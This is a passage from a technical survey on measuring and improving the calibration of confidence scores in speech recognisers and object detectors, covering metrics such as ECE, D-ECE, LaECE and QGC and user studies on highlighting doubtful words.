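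| Common Voice, words | Softmax | 23.84% | 47.21% | 0.792 | −0.485 |
| | Score and rank | 18.62% | 32.78% | 0.778 | −0.198 |

For tokens, the module did better than the softmax scores on every measure. For words in clean speech, it cut MCE by more than half, but AUROC fell from 0.931 to 0.899. This means that in pairs of one right and one wrong word, the wrong word was ranked higher 10.1% of the time, up from 6.9%. The softmax scores would therefore be better for an editor who wants to check the most doubtful words first, while the module would probably be better for a program that accepts every word with at least a 90% chance of being right.

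Jia and Van hamme rejected temperature scaling because a single temperature can't correct both underconfidence and overconfidence. Isotonic regression can, and it would leave the ranking almost unchanged, so it may be possible to have both good calibration and good ranking. They didn't include it in the comparison.

ECE was small even for softmax because nearly every word was right. Suppose a recogniser gives 950 of 1,000 words a confidence of 0.98, and 98% of them are right. It gives the other 50 words a confidence of 0.6, but only 40% are right. The gap is zero for the first group and 0.2 for the second, so the ECE is 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%. Yet the 50 doubtful words are the ones an editor would look at, and their confidence is far too high. Even a recogniser that was certain of every word would have an ECE of at most 4.6% on the clean set, because its ECE can't exceed the share of words that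 are wrong.

A confidence estimator can have a low ECE and still barely distinguish correct words from incorrect ones. Jia and Van hamme retrained their word-level module without the word's score, its most informative input. ECE stayed at 0.35%, but AUROC dropped from 0.899 to 0.605 and NCE from 0.356 to 0.065. The retrained module was well calibrated because it gave most words a confidence close to the overall accuracy.

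MCE has the opposite weakness, since a single group with few words can determine it. Jia and Van hamme also set the number and boundaries of the groups from the data, so the MCEs of two estimators can come from groups of very different sizes. An estimator with a low MCE can also discriminate poorly. For a transducer, the word-level module had the lowest MCE of all the methods, 11.95% compared with 25.56% for softmax, but its AUROC was 0.768, compared with softmax's 0.908.

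Poor calibration may not show up in measures of discrimination. *Accurate and Reliable Confidence Estimation Based on Non-Autoregressive End-to-End Speech Recognition System* (2023) describes two estimators with equal area under the curve, but one had 15% to 23% less calibration error for whole utterances than the other.

An estimator's score also depends on whether the test measures how well it finds correct words or wrong ones. On clean LibriSpeech, Aggarwal and colleagues found that the area under the precision-recall curve for correct words was nearly the same with softmax (0.992) and the large adapted Whisper (0.997). For wrong words, it was 0.204 with softmax and 0.643 with the adapted Whisper. Wang and colleagues warn that the many correct words dominate the usual curves and make an estimator look better than it is.

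### Unfamiliar recordings

The module's token MCE on Common Voice was 19.59%, which was better than softmax's 34.77% but more than four times the module's 4.50% on clean audiobooks. Calibration results from clean audiobooks are therefore weak evidence of how well calibrated the scores will be on other speech. The word-level NCE was negative for both methods, although an AUROC of almost 0.8 shows that the scores still helped separate correct output from errors. The recogniser got almost half the words wrong, and the confidences were mostly too high for that error rate.

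Jia and Van hamme largely fixed this by retraining the module on 20,000 Common Voice recordings without changing the recogniser. Token MCE fell to 6.67%, while word-level AUROC rose to 0.891 and NCE to 0.412.

Training a confidence estimator takes a fair amount of transcribed speech. Parashar and colleagues trained a module like that of Qiu and colleagues on four collections of conversation recorded from a distance. With thresholds at which 70% of flagged tokens were wrong, the module found 44.4% of the wrong tokens in CHiME-6, compared with 18.5% for entropy. On DiPCo, another set of dinner parties with only 0.7 hours of training speech, it found 2.5%, compared with 11.0% for entropy. Parashar and colleagues' own estimator found 10.0% on DiPCo, but 24.4% when they trained it on the 28.5 hours of CHiME-6 instead, so a larger collection of similar speech was more useful than a tiny one from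 the same source.

### Finding errors with commercial systems

Researchers compare their confidence modules on curves and averages, but someone correcting a transcript needs to know which words to check. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested the confidence scores of nine systems on 90 three-minute English recordings. The systems were Whisper and eight commercial services, including those of Amazon, Google and IBM. Kuhn and colleagues aligned the 810 transcripts with their references, which gave 394,348 word pairs, and left the 7,489 deleted words among these out of the scoring.

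Kuhn and colleagues marked every word below a confidence threshold as a suspected error and calculated the F1 score, which ranged from 0.33 for AssemblyAI to 0.55 for Deepgram. Roughly half the marked words were wrong, and roughly half of all errors were marked. These figures are optimistic because the team chose the best threshold for each transcript, which requires already knowing the errors. The best threshold averaged 0.55 for AssemblyAI and 0.94 for Google, and varied a lot between recordings for Whisper.

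The AUROC values look better, at 0.68 to 0.87, because errors are rare. Suppose 80 of 1,000 words are wrong, and a threshold flags 60% of them and 5% of the correct words. That is 48 wrong words and 46 correct ones, so almost half the flags are false alarms and the F1 score is 0.55.

Confidence worked better for whole transcripts. Within each system, recordings with lower average confidence tended to have more errors, with rank correlations between −0.42 and −0.88. The evaluation tested the scores that the services give customers, regardless of how they are computed, so it doesn't show how well the best published estimators would do on the same recordings.

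### Highlighting doubtful words

Kuhn and colleagues then asked 36 native German speakers to correct three Whisper transcripts. Each person worked once with no words underlined, once with about 4% underlined, and once with 13% to 21% underlined. The transcript scrolled along with the audio, and participants had to correct it in one pass without replaying anything.

The corrections cut the word error rate by 47% without highlighting, 48% with light highlighting and 45% with heavy highlighting. The differences were not statistically significant. Participants did notice the marks. With light highlighting, the odds that they changed a word were 2.6 times as high if it was marked. On a scale from 1 (very irritating) to 7 (very helpful), they rated light highlighting 4.1 and heavy highlighting 3.3. Of the 16 who commented on the highlighting, 10 called it irritating.

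The trial is good evidence against a large benefit in this setting. The gains varied by about 15 percentage points from person to person, so a trial with 36 people could miss an improvement of a few points. The setting was also narrow, with students and researchers working in one language on transcripts that were already accurate (word error rates of 5.5% to 6.3%). Real-time editing leaves little time to act on a warning. Kuhn and colleagues think highlighting would be equally ineffective for people who can stop and replay the audio, but they didn't test that.

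Two earlier studies gave people more time but used older recognisers. In Sperber, Neubig and colleagues' *Optimizing Computer-Assisted Transcription Quality with Iterative User Interfaces* (2016), nine transcribers corrected segments of TED talks at their own pace. After correction, the word error rate was 13.4% when doubtful words were coloured red and 13.1% when they were not. The colouring had almost no effect on speed.

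Vertanen and Kristensson (2008), in *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition*, found a likely reason. Their 16 participants dictated short paragraphs and then clicked on the mistakes. Participants found 84% of the errors when doubtful words were underlined and 81% when they weren't, a difference that was not significant. But they found 92% of the errors that were underlined, compared with 81% of the same kind of error without underlining. For errors that the underlining missed, the figure fell from 82% to 71%. The fall wasn't statistically significant, but it fits the idea that people stop checking words that a program hasn't marked. If so, highlighting helps only when the confidence scores miss few errors, and the systems that Kuhn and colleagues tested missed about half.

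In *Can confidence scores help users post-editing speech recognizer output?*, Endo, Ward and Terada (2002) proposed highlighting suspect words and adding a command to jump to the next one, and thought their simple experiments promising. Bondarenko and colleagues (2026) still list quick correction without reading the whole transcript as a use for confidence scores. None of the three trials tested this, since participants had the full text in front of them. Correcting only the highlighted words would save time but leave every high-confidence error in the transcript.

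Sound may convey confidence better than colour to people who can't look at a screen. In Nowrin and Vertanen's *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024), 48 people spoke sentences, heard a synthetic voice read back the transcript, and said whether it contained a mistake. They judged correctly 85% of the time when the voice slowed down for low-confidence transcripts, 80% when it always spoke at normal speed and 76% when it always spoke slowly. Only the difference between 85% and 76% was statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that slowing down for low-confidence transcripts is better than always speaking at normal speed.

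### Deciding where to spend effort

Confidence has been more useful for deciding which recordings need more work. Qiu and colleagues used it to choose between a recogniser on a phone and a larger system on a server. The phone's recogniser was better at everyday searches, with 5.2% word errors against 6.4%, and much worse at sentences with rare place names, with 17.9% against 9.7%. When the phone sent every utterance with confidence below 0.85 to the server, it kept 87% of the searches and 53% of the place-name sentences. The combined error rates were 5.2% and 9.6%, as good as the better system on each test or slightly better. (The place-name sentences were synthetic speech.)

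Before their transcribers started work, Sperber and colleagues similarly used confidence to pick segments containing 53% of the words. The recogniser's word error rate was 21.2% in those segments and 2.5% in the rest, so the transcribers could skip almost half the text and leave few errors uncorrected. Confidence was very effective for choosing segments, although showing the same kind of score as a colour within a segment made no difference.

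Parashar and colleagues used confidence to decide when to interrupt a speaker and ask them to repeat a few words. On meeting recordings, this removed 16% of the word errors when the repeated words came from a close microphone, and 23% when they came from a speech synthesiser. It required about six interruptions a minute, counting each repeated word as a twentieth of an interruption, which would be a lot in a real meeting. The replies were simulated, so the experiment did not test whether speakers would tolerate the interruptions.

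## Measuring the calibration of object detection scores

An object detector gives each box a class and a score, which people usually read as the chance that the box is right. Testing this score involves more choices than testing the score of a word or an image label, because a detection score can combine several quantities and the software discards most boxes before anyone sees them.

### What the score contains

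Detectors compute the score in different ways. Faster R-CNN, a widely used two-stage detector, first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each one with a softmax over the object classes and "background". RetinaNet and FCOS, which are single-stage detectors, compute a separate probability for each class, so the probabilities for one box needn't add up to one. This suits images in which objects overlap, such as a person and a bicycle that fill much the same area.

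Some detectors also estimate objectness, the chance that a box contains an object of any kind, and multiply it by the class probability. With an objectness of 0.9 and a probability of 0.8 for "pedestrian", the score is 0.72. Neither factor describes how well the box fits. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues, 2020) mentions IoU-Net, a detector that separately predicts the overlap with the true box because ordinary confidence doesn't measure it directly. Multiplying the pedestrian's score by a predicted overlap of 0.75 would reduce it to 0.54.

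### How post-processing selects the boxes

A detector computes many overlapping candidate boxes for each object, then reduces them to a short list. According to *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023), it usually drops candidates classified as background, removes duplicates, and keeps a fixed number of the most confident boxes, normally 100 per image on COCO. The usual way to remove duplicates is non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the most confident box, deletes the boxes that overlap it by more than a set IoU, usually within the same class, and repeats with the next most confident remaining box. If two pedestrians walk side by side, NMS may delete a correct box around one of them.

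These steps can change a detector's apparent calibration. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that Faster R-CNN was underconfident about object classes before post-processing and overconfident afterwards. This is probably partly because NMS keeps the highest-scoring box among those that overlap. If five nearly identical boxes have scores scattered around 0.7, the one kept might have a score of 0.8, although it is hardly more likely to be right than the others.

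Testers usually also ignore boxes below a score cut-off, and the choice of cut-off can hide or reveal miscalibration. Suppose a detector gives ten boxes a confidence of 0.8 but only five are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3. If the tester also counts 90 boxes on empty background with a confidence of 0.02, the average gap falls to 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.048. For Faster R-CNN on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, *Beyond Classification* (Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko, 2023) reports a calibration error of 22.6% with a cut-off of 0.1 and 28.5% with a cut-off of 0.5.

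### Precision in place of accuracy

The most common measure for detectors is the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) of Küppers and colleagues. It groups boxes by confidence, like ordinary ECE, and compares each group's mean confidence with its precision:

D-ECE = Σ (boxes in group / all boxes) × |precision − mean confidence|

Computing accuracy would also require counting the places where the detector correctly reported nothing, which a tester can't do from the final boxes alone. Küppers and colleagues also considered calibrating against recall, but a missed object has no confidence score to calibrate.

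A low D-ECE can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a detector gives 100 boxes a confidence of 0.8. Half are near the centre of the image, where 90% are right, and half are near the edges, where 70% are right. Overall precision is 0.8, so D-ECE is zero, yet the detector is overconfident by 0.1 near the edges, where pedestrians step in from the roadside. Küppers and colleagues found a real case on COCO, where the R-FCN detector's calibration error grew towards the edges of the image.

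Their fuller version of D-ECE therefore groups boxes by position and size as well as confidence. In the example where the errors cancel, separating centre from edge raises the measured error from 0 to 0.1. They extended recalibration in the same way, so it could adjust confidence differently for a small box at the edge and a large box in the centre. The table gives D-ECE in percent for SSD, a fast single-stage detector, on COCO with an IoU threshold of 0.75.

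| Recalibration | Grouped by confidence only | Also by position | Also by size | By both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7 | 18.8 | 19.5 | 18.1 |
| Uses confidence only | 1.3 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 7.6 |
| Also uses the box properties in that column | – | 5.9 | 5.5 | 4.1 |

The second row uses histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the precision of its group in held-out data. The third uses a form of Platt scaling that also takes the box's position, size or both as inputs. Histogram binning nearly eliminated the ordinary D-ECE but left an error of 10.8% when the test also grouped boxes by size. Position mattered less than size for this detector, and using it as an input didn't help.

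Finer grouping leaves fewer boxes in each group. Dividing confidence, horizontal position, vertical position, width and height into five intervals each gives 3,125 groups. Küppers and colleagues ignored groups with fewer than eight boxes, and used fewer confidence intervals when they added box properties. These choices probably explain why the error without recalibration is lower in the later columns of the table than in the first, since splitting existing groups can't reduce the average gap, so only values in the same column are comparable.

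D-ECE also depends heavily on the IoU threshold at which a box counts as correct. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.75 increased the error of the same Faster R-CNN detector from 19.2% to 32.5%. The threshold can also change which detector looks better calibrated. On Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, Popordanoska and colleagues measured an error of 8.0% for RetinaNet and 15.8% for FCOS at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.75, the error was 17.9% for RetinaNet and 15.6% for FCOS.

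### Asking confidence to reflect overlap

D-ECE treats a box that barely passes the IoU threshold the same as one that fits perfectly. Oksuz and colleagues wanted confidence to describe the fit too, so their localisation-aware ECE (LaECE) compares it with precision multiplied by the mean IoU of the correct boxes. They compute the error for each class and average over the classes, which stops common classes from dominating the result:

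LaECE = average over classes of Σ (boxes in group / all boxes of the class) × |mean confidence − precision × mean IoU|

Suppose ten boxes of one class have a confidence of 0.8, and eight of them are right, with a mean IoU of 0.75. The detector is perfectly calibrated under D-ECE, with a gap of |0.8 − 0.8| = 0, but overconfident under LaECE, with a gap of |0.8 − 0.8 × 0.75| = 0.2. Slides on the same work by Dokania, Oksuz and Joy report an LaECE of roughly 10% to 20% for their baseline detectors, with much better results on the validation set. Their test images came from different datasets than the training and validation images.

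A confidence that satisfies LaECE is harder to interpret, because a value of 0.6 could mean that 60% of the boxes are right and fit perfectly, or that all of them are right with an IoU of 0.6. A car that brakes automatically for pedestrians would need to distinguish these cases. LaECE is more useful when a single number must rank boxes by overall quality.

In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) object that LaECE still gives no credit to a box just below the IoU threshold. They illustrate this with two detected cars whose boxes have IoUs of 0.74 and 0.48. The table gives the confidence that would minimise each error measure for each box on its own. The first two measures use a threshold of 0.5.

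| Overlap with the car | D-ECE | LaECE | LaECE₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |

Their LaECE₀ sets the threshold to zero and compares each group's mean confidence with its mean IoU, counting the IoU as zero for boxes that match no object. If the two wrong boxes in the ten-box example each had an IoU of 0.4 with an object, the mean IoU would be (8 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.4)/10 = 0.68 and the gap would shrink from 0.2 to 0.12.

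Kuzucu and colleagues also propose LaACE₀, which puts each box in its own group and averages |confidence − IoU|. This avoids having to choose group boundaries, but it rewards overconfidence in some cases, as question-answer trust does. Suppose that 60% of boxes of a certain kind have an IoU of 0.9 and the other 40% land on empty background, so their mean IoU is 0.54. If the detector gives them all a confidence of 0.54, LaECE₀ is zero and LaACE₀ is 0.43. Raising the confidence to 0.9 worsens LaECE₀ to 0.36 but improves LaACE₀ to 0.36.

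Some researchers account for how well boxes fit by averaging D-ECE over the ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, as they do with average precision. Kuzucu and colleagues advise against this because different thresholds can require conflicting confidences for the same box. A box with an IoU of 0.74 is right at five thresholds and wrong at the other five. For this box alone, the average gap is 0.5(1 − p) + 0.5p = 0.5 whatever its confidence p, so no confidence scores better than another.

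### Estimating the error without groups

Popordanoska and colleagues put these definitions into one framework. They first measure the similarity between a predicted box and its matching object, usually by IoU. A "link function" then turns the similarity into a correctness value z between 0 and 1. A step at 0.5 makes z either 0 or 1, which gives the D-ECE definition of correctness. If z is the IoU itself, confidence should equal overlap. A ramp can count a box as partly correct, for example by rising from 0 at an IoU of 0.5 to 1 at an IoU of 1.

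They then replace the groups with a kernel, a function k that gives more weight to boxes with similar confidence. For each box v with confidence s_v, the estimator predicts its correctness from all the other boxes u:

CE = average over boxes v of |Σ k(s_v, s_u) z_u / Σ k(s_v, s_u) − s_v|

Suppose one box has a confidence of 0.80. Two other boxes with similar confidence are correct and have weights of 1 and 0.8. A third, with much lower confidence, is wrong and has a weight of 0.1. The estimated correctness is (1 + 0.8)/(1 + 0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 0.95, so the gap for the first box is 0.15.

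This avoids jumps when a score crosses a group boundary, and the estimate approaches the true error as the number of boxes grows. Its practical advantage for measurement seems small, though. On artificial data with a known calibration error, the kernel estimate and D-ECE were about equally good with a few thousand boxes. The kernel estimate also takes more computation, because it compares every pair of boxes. Its main advantage is that it changes smoothly with the scores, so a training algorithm can reduce it directly. Like D-ECE, it depends on the cut-off and the definition of correctness.

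Another choice is whether to average over boxes or over images. If one image has 20 boxes with a mean gap of 0.3 and another has a single box with no gap, the average is 0.29 over boxes and 0.15 over images. Zhang and Su studied infrared images in which people are only a few pixels wide. They prefer to average over images because an operator looks at whole images, and they call averaging over boxes inherently unreliable. In their data, however, the two averages differed by only about 0.003.

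### Adding the missed objects

None of these errors increases when a detector misses an object. Conde, Lopes and Premebida (2023), in *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection*, call such measures local, because they test only the boxes the detector returned. Their global measures treat a missed object as one to which the detector gave a confidence of zero. The simplest is the quadratic global calibration score (QGC), a sum of squared errors like those in the Brier score:

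QGC = Σ over right boxes (1 − p)² + Σ over wrong boxes p² + number of missed objects

If the detector in the ten-box example also missed two objects, QGC would be 8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 + 2 = 3.6, while D-ECE would still be zero. Conde and colleagues report the total instead of the average because a detector could lower an average by adding many low-confidence boxes on empty background. The total grows with the size of the test set, so it is only useful for comparing detectors on the same images.

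A second measure, the spherical global calibration score (SGC), uses a different proper scoring rule. A right box costs 1 − p/r and a wrong one 1 − (1 − p)/r, where r = √(p² + (1 − p)²), and a missed object again costs 1. SGC behaved much like QGC in tests, and Conde and colleagues suggest reporting only one of them. They recommend pairing it with their expected global calibration error (EGCE), which is D-ECE without the division by the number of boxes and with one change. In the group with the highest confidence, it replaces precision with

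right boxes / (right boxes + wrong boxes + missed objects)

EGCE weights this group's gap by the number of boxes in it, and the published formula counts only returned boxes. With the paper's 15 groups, a detector that never gives a confidence above 0.93 has no boxes in the top group, so its missed objects add nothing to EGCE, a problem QGC doesn't have.

QGC tends to reward a lower cut-off. Suppose a box has confidence p and is right with probability p, and the tester would count its object as missed without it. Adding the box changes the expected QGC by

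p[(1 − p)² − 1] + (1 − p)p² = −p²

This is an improvement however small p is. An operator therefore can't use QGC to decide where to set the cut-off, because it doesn't account for the effort of looking at a screen full of doubtful boxes.

In tests with YOLOv5 detectors, the global measures tracked image degradation better than D-ECE did. As Conde and colleagues added noise and blur to Pascal VOC images, all three global measures rose steadily and almost doubled, while D-ECE rose slightly and then fell. Histogram binning improved D-ECE on the clean images but none of the global measures. Combining detections from flipped and resized copies of each image slightly improved the global measures, probably because it can find objects that a single pass misses. These results show that QGC reflects detection accuracy as well as calibration, and recalibrating the returned boxes can't recover a missed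 object. A tester who wants to know whether the confidence scores are justified therefore still needs D-ECE or a similar measure alongside QGC.

### Problems with the usual comparison

Kuzucu and colleagues criticise studies in which researchers computed D-ECE on boxes with confidence of at least 0.3, but average precision (AP) on the 100 most confident boxes in each image. The two numbers therefore describe different sets of boxes, and both sets may differ from the one a user would see. AP also doesn't help in choosing a cut-off, because it is highest when the detector keeps every box.

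A fixed cut-off also favours some detectors over others. Kuzucu and colleagues compared five detectors on COCO, and RS R-CNN had the highest D-ECE at a cut-off of 0.3 but the lowest at 0.7. They found a similar problem with Cal-DETR, a version of the transformer-based detector Deformable DETR trained to be well calibrated. Cal-DETR beat ordinary Deformable DETR with temperature scaling only at 0.3, the cut-off its field had adopted. Temperature scaling was significantly better at the other cut-offs.

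Their alternative measures calibration with LaECE₀ or LaACE₀ and accuracy with the localisation-recall-precision error (LRP), on the same boxes for both:

LRP = (wrong boxes + missed objects + Σ location errors) / (right boxes + wrong boxes + missed objects)

The location error of a correct box runs from 0 for a perfect fit to 1 for a box that only just passes the IoU threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, an IoU of 0.75 gives a location error of 0.5. If the detector in the example returns eight correct boxes, each with this location error, and two wrong ones, and misses two objects, LRP is (2 + 2 + 8 × 0.5)/12 = 0.67. A lower LRP is better. LRP rises if the cut-off is so low that it adds wrong boxes or so high that it misses objects, so each detector has its own best cut-off, which a tester can find on validation images. A detector also can't get a good LRP by returning only its easiest objects,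 because the objects it misses count as errors.

### Recalibration or training

Many of the studies that Kuzucu and colleagues criticise propose new training methods. In *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection*, for example, Pathiraja, Gunawardhana and Khan (2023) run the detector several times on each training image with random parts of the network switched off, and treat small variation between runs as certainty. They add two penalties to the usual training objective. One compares the average of confidence and certainty for each class with how often that class occurs in the batch, and the other compares certainty about a box's position with its IoU. *Bridging Precision and Confidence* (2023) uses a simpler penalty that raises confidence for accurate predictions and lowers it for inaccurate ones. Both papers report lower calibration errors than the baselines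 they tested, on familiar and unfamiliar images.

Kuzucu and colleagues argue that the baselines in this literature were too weak. Most comparisons included only one recalibration method, temperature scaling, and researchers usually fitted it on a different dataset from the one they tested on. The table gives results for COCO with the usual cut-off of 0.3.

| Detector | Data used for recalibration | D-ECE | AP |
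|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | none | 12.8 | 44.1 |
| Cal-DETR | none | 8.7 | 44.4 |
| Deformable DETR, isotonic regression | Objects365 | 14.2 | 44.1 |
| Deformable DETR, isotonic regression | COCO | 1.3 | 44.1 |

Isotonic regression fitted on COCO images beat Cal-DETR by 7.4 points, and by about four points on LaECE₀. The same method fitted on Objects365, another collection of everyday photographs, was worse than no recalibration.

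Cal-DETR also appeared to beat an ordinary detector on Cityscapes because both were undertrained. Researchers had trained Deformable DETR there for 50 epochs, the schedule used for COCO, although Cityscapes has about a fortieth as many training images. Under that schedule, Cal-DETR had a D-ECE of 8.4 and an AP of 28.4, against 13.8 and 26.8 for the ordinary detector. With larger images and four times as many epochs, the ordinary detector did better on both measures, with a D-ECE of 2.9 and an AP of 36.1 against Cal-DETR's 4.0 and 34.9.

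This is strong evidence that a team with labelled images from its own setting should try isotonic regression before retraining a detector. The method also works on newer models. On COCO, it nearly eliminated the ECE of Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector (one that finds objects described in words), at least as measured against the dataset's incomplete labels. But the Objects365 result also supports one of the arguments for training methods. Pathiraja and colleagues point out that a suitable held-out set isn't always available and that images can change after a detector goes into use. For example, a recalibration fitted to images from one city may worsen calibration in another.

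Training for calibration can also improve one measure of calibration while worsening another, so whoever trains a detector this way has to decide in advance what its confidence should mean. Popordanoska and colleagues added their kernel estimate of calibration error to the training objective of FCOS on Cityscapes, with IoU as the target for confidence. The kernel error fell from 14.4% to 13.1%, but D-ECE rose from 13.2% to 17.5%. Temperature scaling reduced both, the kernel error to 13.3% and D-ECE to 12.0%. Training gave much larger gains when they fine-tuned existing detectors on COCO. For RetinaNet, the kernel error fell from 21.9% to 9.7%, while AP fell from 30.8 to 30.1.

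### What rescaling can't fix

Zhang and Su accept the result of Kuzucu and colleagues, and conclude that calibration during training is worthwhile only if it fixes something rescaling can't. Their example is the training penalty based on IoU, which teaches a detector to lower its confidence in tiny people it has found. They argue that rescaling can't correct this training signal because it happens after training.

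The evidence for this argument is less clear than they suggest. They split calibration error into several parts, including how far the training target differs from a yes-or-no verdict based on the normalised Wasserstein distance (NWD) and how far confidence differs from that verdict. Switching the target from IoU to NWD cut the first part from 0.043 to 0.021. But that part depends on the target and the boxes, not directly on the confidences, so choosing a target closer to the verdict will tend to reduce it. The second part, which does depend on confidence, was 0.117 after training with the IoU penalty and 0.109 with the NWD penalty. Rescaling the IoU-trained detector reduced it to 0.104, about the same as the 0.105 of a detector trained with no penalty. Adding isotonic regression to the NWD-trained detector improved calibration further, so the two approaches can work together.

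Their experiment with backgrounds is better evidence that training matters. They divided the infrared training images into blocks of 32 by 32 pixels and slightly changed the brightness and contrast of each block at random, which disrupted the relation between people and their surroundings. On the images where people stood out least, calibration error was 0.073 for a detector trained on ordinary images and 0.049 for one trained on the altered images, with almost the same detection accuracy. They also pasted people from these low-contrast images onto backgrounds from high-contrast ones. Confidence rose by about 0.15 on average, after subtracting the effect of pasting itself, and fell by 0.11 when they did the reverse.

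A function that rescales only confidence does not take the background into account, so it cannot separate two boxes that both have a confidence of 0.7, even if one is more likely to be right because of where it is. Training can separate them, and so can recalibration that uses more information about each box, as Küppers and colleagues showed with box size.

### Rescoring a detector without retraining it

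Zhou and Jia (2026), in *Choosing Supervised Post-Processing for Frozen Person Detectors*, extended the second approach. They kept the parameters of a Faster R-CNN fixed, collected up to 1,000 candidate boxes per image before duplicate removal, and trained a set of small decision trees to predict whether each candidate overlapped a person by at least 0.5. The trees used 100 numbers for each box. Of these, 91 were log-probabilities for classes, six described the box's position and shape, and three described how it compared with the detector's normal output. They then ran NMS on the rescored candidates.

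The table gives results on 319 crowded photographs with 7,246 labelled people. The second row shows the raw scores after applying a better method of combining overlapping boxes and a cut-off tuned for this dataset.

| Method | People found | Unmatched boxes | AP at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's normal output | 5,684 | 1,342 | 74.2 |
| Raw scores, tuned processing | 5,848 | 1,387 | 76.8 |
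| Rescored candidates | 6,004 | 1,366 | 80.1 |

Rescoring found 300 people that tuned processing of the raw scores missed, but lost 144 that it had found, a net gain of 156 with slightly fewer unmatched boxes. A team that relies on a detector to find particular people should therefore check which detections rescoring loses. Rescoring with other inputs, based on statistics of neighbouring boxes, found 6,002 people, so the choice of 100 numbers was not essential. Rescoring took about 95 milliseconds per image in total, compared with 89 for a simple method using raw scores.

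More inputs did not always help. In a separate test on 320 photographs, a model with the class probabilities and box geometry found 5,719 people, fewer than the 5,767 found by a model with only the "person" and "background" probabilities. Adding the three numbers about the detector's normal output to the first model raised its total to 5,994 but also produced 96 more unmatched boxes.

Zhou and Jia evaluated the detections by matches and AP, so their results show better selection of boxes but don't show better calibration. The model's training labels also differ from the verdict used in D-ECE. If five candidate boxes surround one person, all five can be labelled "right", but one-to-one matching would count four as duplicates. A score of 0.8 from this model therefore estimates the chance that a box fits some person before NMS removes overlapping boxes.

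The gains also depended on the type of image. Without refitting, rescoring found 3,030 people in frames from seven street videos, while a simple method using raw scores found 2,994. On photographs from another collection, rescoring found 933 people, fewer than the 942 found by the detector's normal output, and produced more unmatched boxes (845 against 787).

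## Measuring uncertainty about an object's position

A detector might put a box around a pedestrian with a score of 0.9. The score doesn't indicate whether the left edge of that box could be off by two pixels or by twenty, which driver-assistance software also needs to take into account. Some detectors therefore return a probability distribution for the coordinates of each box.

### Where the distribution comes from

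The usual distribution is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a mean and a variance for each coordinate. A full Gaussian also includes covariances, which describe how errors in different coordinates are related. For example, if a box is too far left, both of its vertical edges are too far left.

The method that needs the least computation adds an output branch to the detector that predicts the variances in the same pass as the box. Dropout sampling and ensembles both need more. Dropout sampling runs the detector repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the boxes move. An ensemble compares the outputs of separately trained detectors. In netidee's *Final Evaluation and Conclusion* (2025), a report on a small YOLO detector, the ordinary version processed about 750 images a second and the dropout version about 200.

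The methods also measure different things. A predicted variance can reflect ambiguity in the image, such as a person half hidden by a bush. The spread of predictions from dropout or an ensemble measures how much versions of the model disagree, so it is small if they all make the same mistake.

Sampling also requires a rule for deciding which boxes belong to the same object. Miller, Dayoub and colleagues (2018) compared several in *Evaluating Merging Strategies for Sampling-based Uncertainty Techniques in Object Detection*. The simplest takes the boxes one at a time and adds each to an existing group if its IoU with that group is high enough. Otherwise, the box starts a new group. Stricter versions also require matching labels, or never put two boxes from the same run in one group. The mean of a group gives the final box and the spread gives its uncertainty. If three runs put a pedestrian's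 left edge at 98, 100 and 105 pixels, the mean is 101 and the standard deviation is 3.6.

If the threshold for grouping boxes is too low, two people standing side by side become one object with a large variance, and if it is too high, one person becomes several objects. Methods also differ in how they choose the final box. Campi and colleagues average the coordinates, while *An Uncertainty Estimation Framework for Probabilistic Object Detection* (2021) keeps the most confident box and uses the other boxes in the group only to compute the covariance.

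### Two proper scores for a box

In *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors*, Harakeh and Waslander (2021) objected that researchers were judging these distributions with measures that don't favor accurate estimates of uncertainty. The usual accuracy measure, mAP, ignores the variances, and a distribution can be calibrated without being informative. They argued for proper scoring rules and compared two of them.

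The first is the negative log-likelihood (NLL). For true coordinates z, predicted mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, it is, leaving out a constant,

NLL = ½ [(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) + ln det Σ]

For one coordinate with standard deviation σ, this is ½[(error/σ)² + ln σ²]. The first term penalises errors that are large relative to the stated σ, and the second penalises a large σ.

The second is the energy score (ES). It uses M boxes z₁ to z_M drawn at random from the predicted distribution:

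ES = (1/M) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − z‖ − (1/2M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖

This is the average distance from the sampled boxes to the true one, minus half the average distance between sampled boxes. Lower is better for both scores.

Suppose the errors in the predicted position of a box's left edge follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 4 pixels. The table gives the average scores for three detectors that predict the same position but different standard deviations.

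| Stated standard deviation | Average NLL | Average energy score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels (honest) | 1.89 | 2.26 |
| 40 pixels (overstated) | 3.69 | 9.51 |
| 0.4 pixels (understated) | 49.08 | 2.98 |

The detector whose stated uncertainty matches its actual error has the best NLL and the best energy score. But NLL penalises understating the error far more than overstating it, while the energy score penalises overstating it far more.

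### What went wrong with likelihood

Harakeh and Waslander added variance branches to three detectors and trained each on COCO with both scores.

| Detector | mAP, NLL | mAP, energy score | Position calibration error, NLL | Position calibration error, energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 37.1 | 40.0 | 0.051 | 0.007 |
| RetinaNet | 35.1 | 36.0 | 0.024 | 0.006 |
| Faster R-CNN | 37.1 | 37.3 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

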